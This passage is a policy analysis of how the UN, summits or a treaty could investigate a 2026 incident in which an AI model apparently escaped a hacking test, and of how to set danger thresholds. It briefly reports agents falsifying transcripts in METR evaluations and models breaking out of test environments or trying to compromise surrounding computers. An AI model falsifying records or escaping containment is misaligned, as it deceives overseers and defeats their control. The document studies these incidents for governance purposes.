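At the UN, the Scientific Panel could only study what others had disclosed. The General Assembly could go further by majority vote, setting up a roster of experts and laboratories to investigate AI incidents without creating a permanent inspectorate. Since 1987 the Secretary-General has been able to investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons at any member's request, using a similar roster that governments nominate in advance. In 2013 such a team confirmed the use of sarin near Damascus. Experts investigating an AI incident would still need the host government's permission to enter. The Security Council has stronger powers, but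 its permanent members can block their use, as Russia did in 2017 when it vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

The national AI safety institutes had the necessary skills, and some already had testing agreements with developers. Those agreements focus on models that companies plan to release, so they may not have covered this one.

Treaty inspectors who only counted chips and checked the size of training runs would have seen nothing unusual at a data centre carrying out permitted tests. Scher and colleagues' draft might still have prevented the incident, because its limit on training would almost certainly have ruled out the model. The auditors and testers in Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty would have had the best chance of noticing the trouble in May.

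Inspectors would also need records that AI agents cannot change. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

Aviation shows how an investigation can have legal force without international inspectors. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, and the countries where it was designed, built or registered can send representatives. Investigators look for causes instead of assigning blame, which makes companies and crews more willing to cooperate. A similar rule for AI would have let other governments join an American investigation of OpenAI, but the US government would have had to accept it first.

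### What standard applied, and what followed?

No UN text specifies how securely a developer must contain a model during a hacking test, though Guterres's call for frontier baselines may lead to such a rule. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has respected them. A treaty could set a common standard, but most proposed limits are on computing power, which is a poor measure of whether a test is secure.

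OpenAI decided on its own to stop the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model. It also decides when its tests and models are safe to restart, whereas under a treaty an inspectorate might have been able to require proof that the company had fixed the problem.

European regulators have gone further than the UN or the summits. The EU's AI Office has begun formally requesting information about security at AI companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. California officials acknowledged the limits of the state's AI rules at the August hearing, Mission Local reported. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

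The UN responded mainly by discussing the issue. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Two days later, Bengio asked the Security Council for a licensing system for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, but the Council did not order one.

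### The routes compared

The table covers frontier AI in general. Its last column describes proposals, because no AI treaty with inspectors exists.

| Function | UN process | Summits | Treaty with inspectors (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | A yearly Dialogue open to all states | Meetings of those the host invites | Regular meetings of the parties |
| Scientific assessment | The Scientific Panel, with no right to company data | The International AI Safety Report and a network of testers | Inspection findings, many of them secret |
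| Norm-setting | Recommendations | Declarations and company pledges | Binding duties for parties |
| Technical standards | Voluntary standards from UN agencies | Guides to testing from the institutes | Limits that a technical body can revise |
| Incident notification | No duty to report | No duty to report | A deadline for warning other parties |
| Verification | None | Voluntary tests by some institutes | Chip registers, audits and site visits |
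| Enforcement | Security Council measures, subject to veto | Public criticism | Loss of chips or trade, and sanctions |
| Help for poorer states | Training centres, with a fund under discussion | Voluntary pledges on access | A possible reward for joining |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The summits look stronger on scientific assessment of frontier AI because the institutes can test some models themselves, but the Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and covers harms that the institutes rarely study. For incident notification, the UN already has its directory of government contacts for cyber incidents. Because the attack on Hugging Face was a hack, officials could have used the directory to warn one another, but nothing obliged them to.

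The institutes' tests are only a weak form of verification, since a company can refuse them. The treaty's advantage on norms is also less certain than it appears. A treaty can be binding and still require very little, as the Council of Europe convention does of the EU. The companies' promise in Seoul not to deploy an unsafe model was demanding, but it could not be enforced.

Enforcement is the most doubtful part of the treaty route. Sanctions might work against a small state that needs foreign chips, but they would be much less credible against the United States or China, which could block them under some of the draft treaties.

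### New York University's plan

No route performs every function well, so some researchers want to connect them. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed using the first two Global Dialogues to prepare a single "Global AI Governance Roadmap". It would have six annexes:

- a common framework for testing frontier models
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
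- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism for making national rules compatible
- a paper on how to coordinate the institutions involved

The work would take 24 months. In the first six, governments would map existing initiatives and agree on the annexes. Over the next year, they would develop the content at roundtables, with the Scientific Panel supplying briefs on subjects such as safety thresholds. They would spend the last six months negotiating a text to send to the General Assembly. A small secretariat would keep the process moving.

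The plan sensibly leaves most technical work to the bodies that already do it. National regulators and the Panel would develop the testing framework together, drawing on the G7's Hiroshima process, and standards bodies would keep writing standards. But the plan ends in a negotiation that the Dialogue has no mandate to hold, and the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget.

The review of the Global Digital Compact could provide the missing mandate. Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028, while the Center on International Cooperation gives a date of September 2027. He notes that governments could also use the review to end the UN's AI mandate.

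Putting six subjects in one package would make concessions easier to trade, but a government that dislikes the declaration on information could then delay the testing framework. Governments could reduce this risk by letting each annex proceed as soon as it is ready.

### Several linked institutions

The annex on coordination would offer governments three models: a council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, or an observatory. A council could decide which body does what, but states would first have to negotiate its powers. An inter-agency mechanism would be easier to create, though it would have no authority over the G7 or the AI safety institutes. An observatory would not threaten any other body's role and could start by collecting incident reports.

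Nuclear governance already works through linked institutions. The IAEA inspects, a group of supplier countries coordinates export controls, and plant operators review one another's safety through an association they founded after Chernobyl. Each has members suited to its task, and a dispute in one does not automatically stop the others.

AI bodies have begun to make similar connections. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission said it would align incident reporting under the AI Act with the OECD's framework wherever possible. The guidance covers high-risk systems but not the reporting duty that would matter most for frontier AI, which is the separate one for the most powerful general-purpose models. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act also lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A company's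 warning to the EU could therefore reach other governments without a new global institution.

### From a danger threshold to inspection

The routes could also work in sequence. For example, the Scientific Panel could describe a danger threshold, a few capable states could adopt it, the General Assembly could endorse it, and a treaty could then add inspection.

The Panel might start with how often a model breaks out of a standard test environment. It could describe the danger at each rate, but its mandate bars it from telling governments where to set the limit. Even this would be hard, because the rate can depend heavily on how the model is run. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A threshold would therefore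 have to specify the whole setup as well as the model. The Panel's work could also fail if companies withheld their data or if its members disagreed about what the results meant.

Adoption by a few states would matter most, because it could change what developers do even if the sequence went no further. The 21 national leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 are obvious candidates, but their countries would cover little frontier AI development without the United States and China. The US government has opposed the Panel, so it might adopt a similar threshold without citing a UN report. That would be good enough for safety. Competition between the two countries is a larger threat to adoption, since either might wait for the other or set the threshold so high that no current model reached it.

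The General Assembly's endorsement would then spread the threshold to countries that did not help write it. There is an encouraging precedent in fishing. In 1989 South Pacific states agreed to ban long driftnets, which catch dolphins and turtles along with fish. In 1991 the Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas, and the main fishing nations largely complied, partly because the United States threatened trade sanctions. On AI, the United States would be one of the states under pressure. The Assembly might also weaken the threshold, or split over it as its committee did over Russia's draft. A failed vote would help opponents, so the founding states should seek endorsement only when they have broad support, and apply the threshold in the meantime.

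A treaty would face the strongest resistance, because inspectors would need access to models and internal records. OpenAI let METR publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts from its agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. It would be far more reluctant to show such material to Chinese inspectors. Legislatures could also refuse to ratify the treaty, and a threshold fixed in it could become obsolete.

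If each of the four steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 41% of the time. At 50% each, that falls to about 6%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the risk of not completing the sequence is a good reason to make each step useful by itself. The steps can also happen in a different order. For example, the United States and China could start inspecting each other's largest data centres before the Assembly endorsed anything.

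### Do overlapping forums help or hurt?

Critics of this patchwork say it lets states choose the weakest body. Russia has long argued that talks on autonomous weapons belong in the weapons convention, where it can block any decision. Oweke warns that without a credible central mechanism, states will compete to spread rules that favour themselves. Camelli and de Mooij fear a race to the bottom. They cite an OECD count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025, far more than a small diplomatic mission could follow.

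Mutual recognition of safety tests, which Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica proposed in Geneva, could make this worse. If all countries accepted each other's certificates, a developer could go to the most lenient tester and sell everywhere. The plan would need a minimum standard before recognition began.

The argument for overlapping forums is that work can continue in one when another is blocked. When the nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty were blocked in other forums, their supporters could move them to the General Assembly. The same has happened with AI on a smaller scale, since the institutes kept testing models after the summit declarations had stopped mentioning severe risks. One powerful government could more easily have paralysed a single global body.

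States sometimes change forums to get stricter rules. In the 1980s the United States and European governments wanted stricter patent protection than developing countries would accept at the UN's intellectual property agency. They took the matter to world trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets, and obtained a binding agreement in 1994. Forum choice therefore tends to favour the states with the most to offer or withhold, which in frontier AI are mainly the United States and China.

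In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp found that a central body could be more efficient and better able to discourage states from seeking out weaker rules, but could also be slow and brittle. Their conclusion that the details matter seems right, and one of the most important details is which function is being centralised. A second scientific assessment costs money but can catch errors in the first, whereas a second set of limits on developers is more dangerous because a government can sign the weaker set and claim to have done its part.

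In shipping, overlap can raise standards instead. Owners can register their ships in countries with lax oversight, but since 1982 European port authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships, and they can detain a dangerous ship regardless of where it is registered. Countries that supply advanced chips could use their leverage in the same way, whichever forum's rules the buyer's government preferred.
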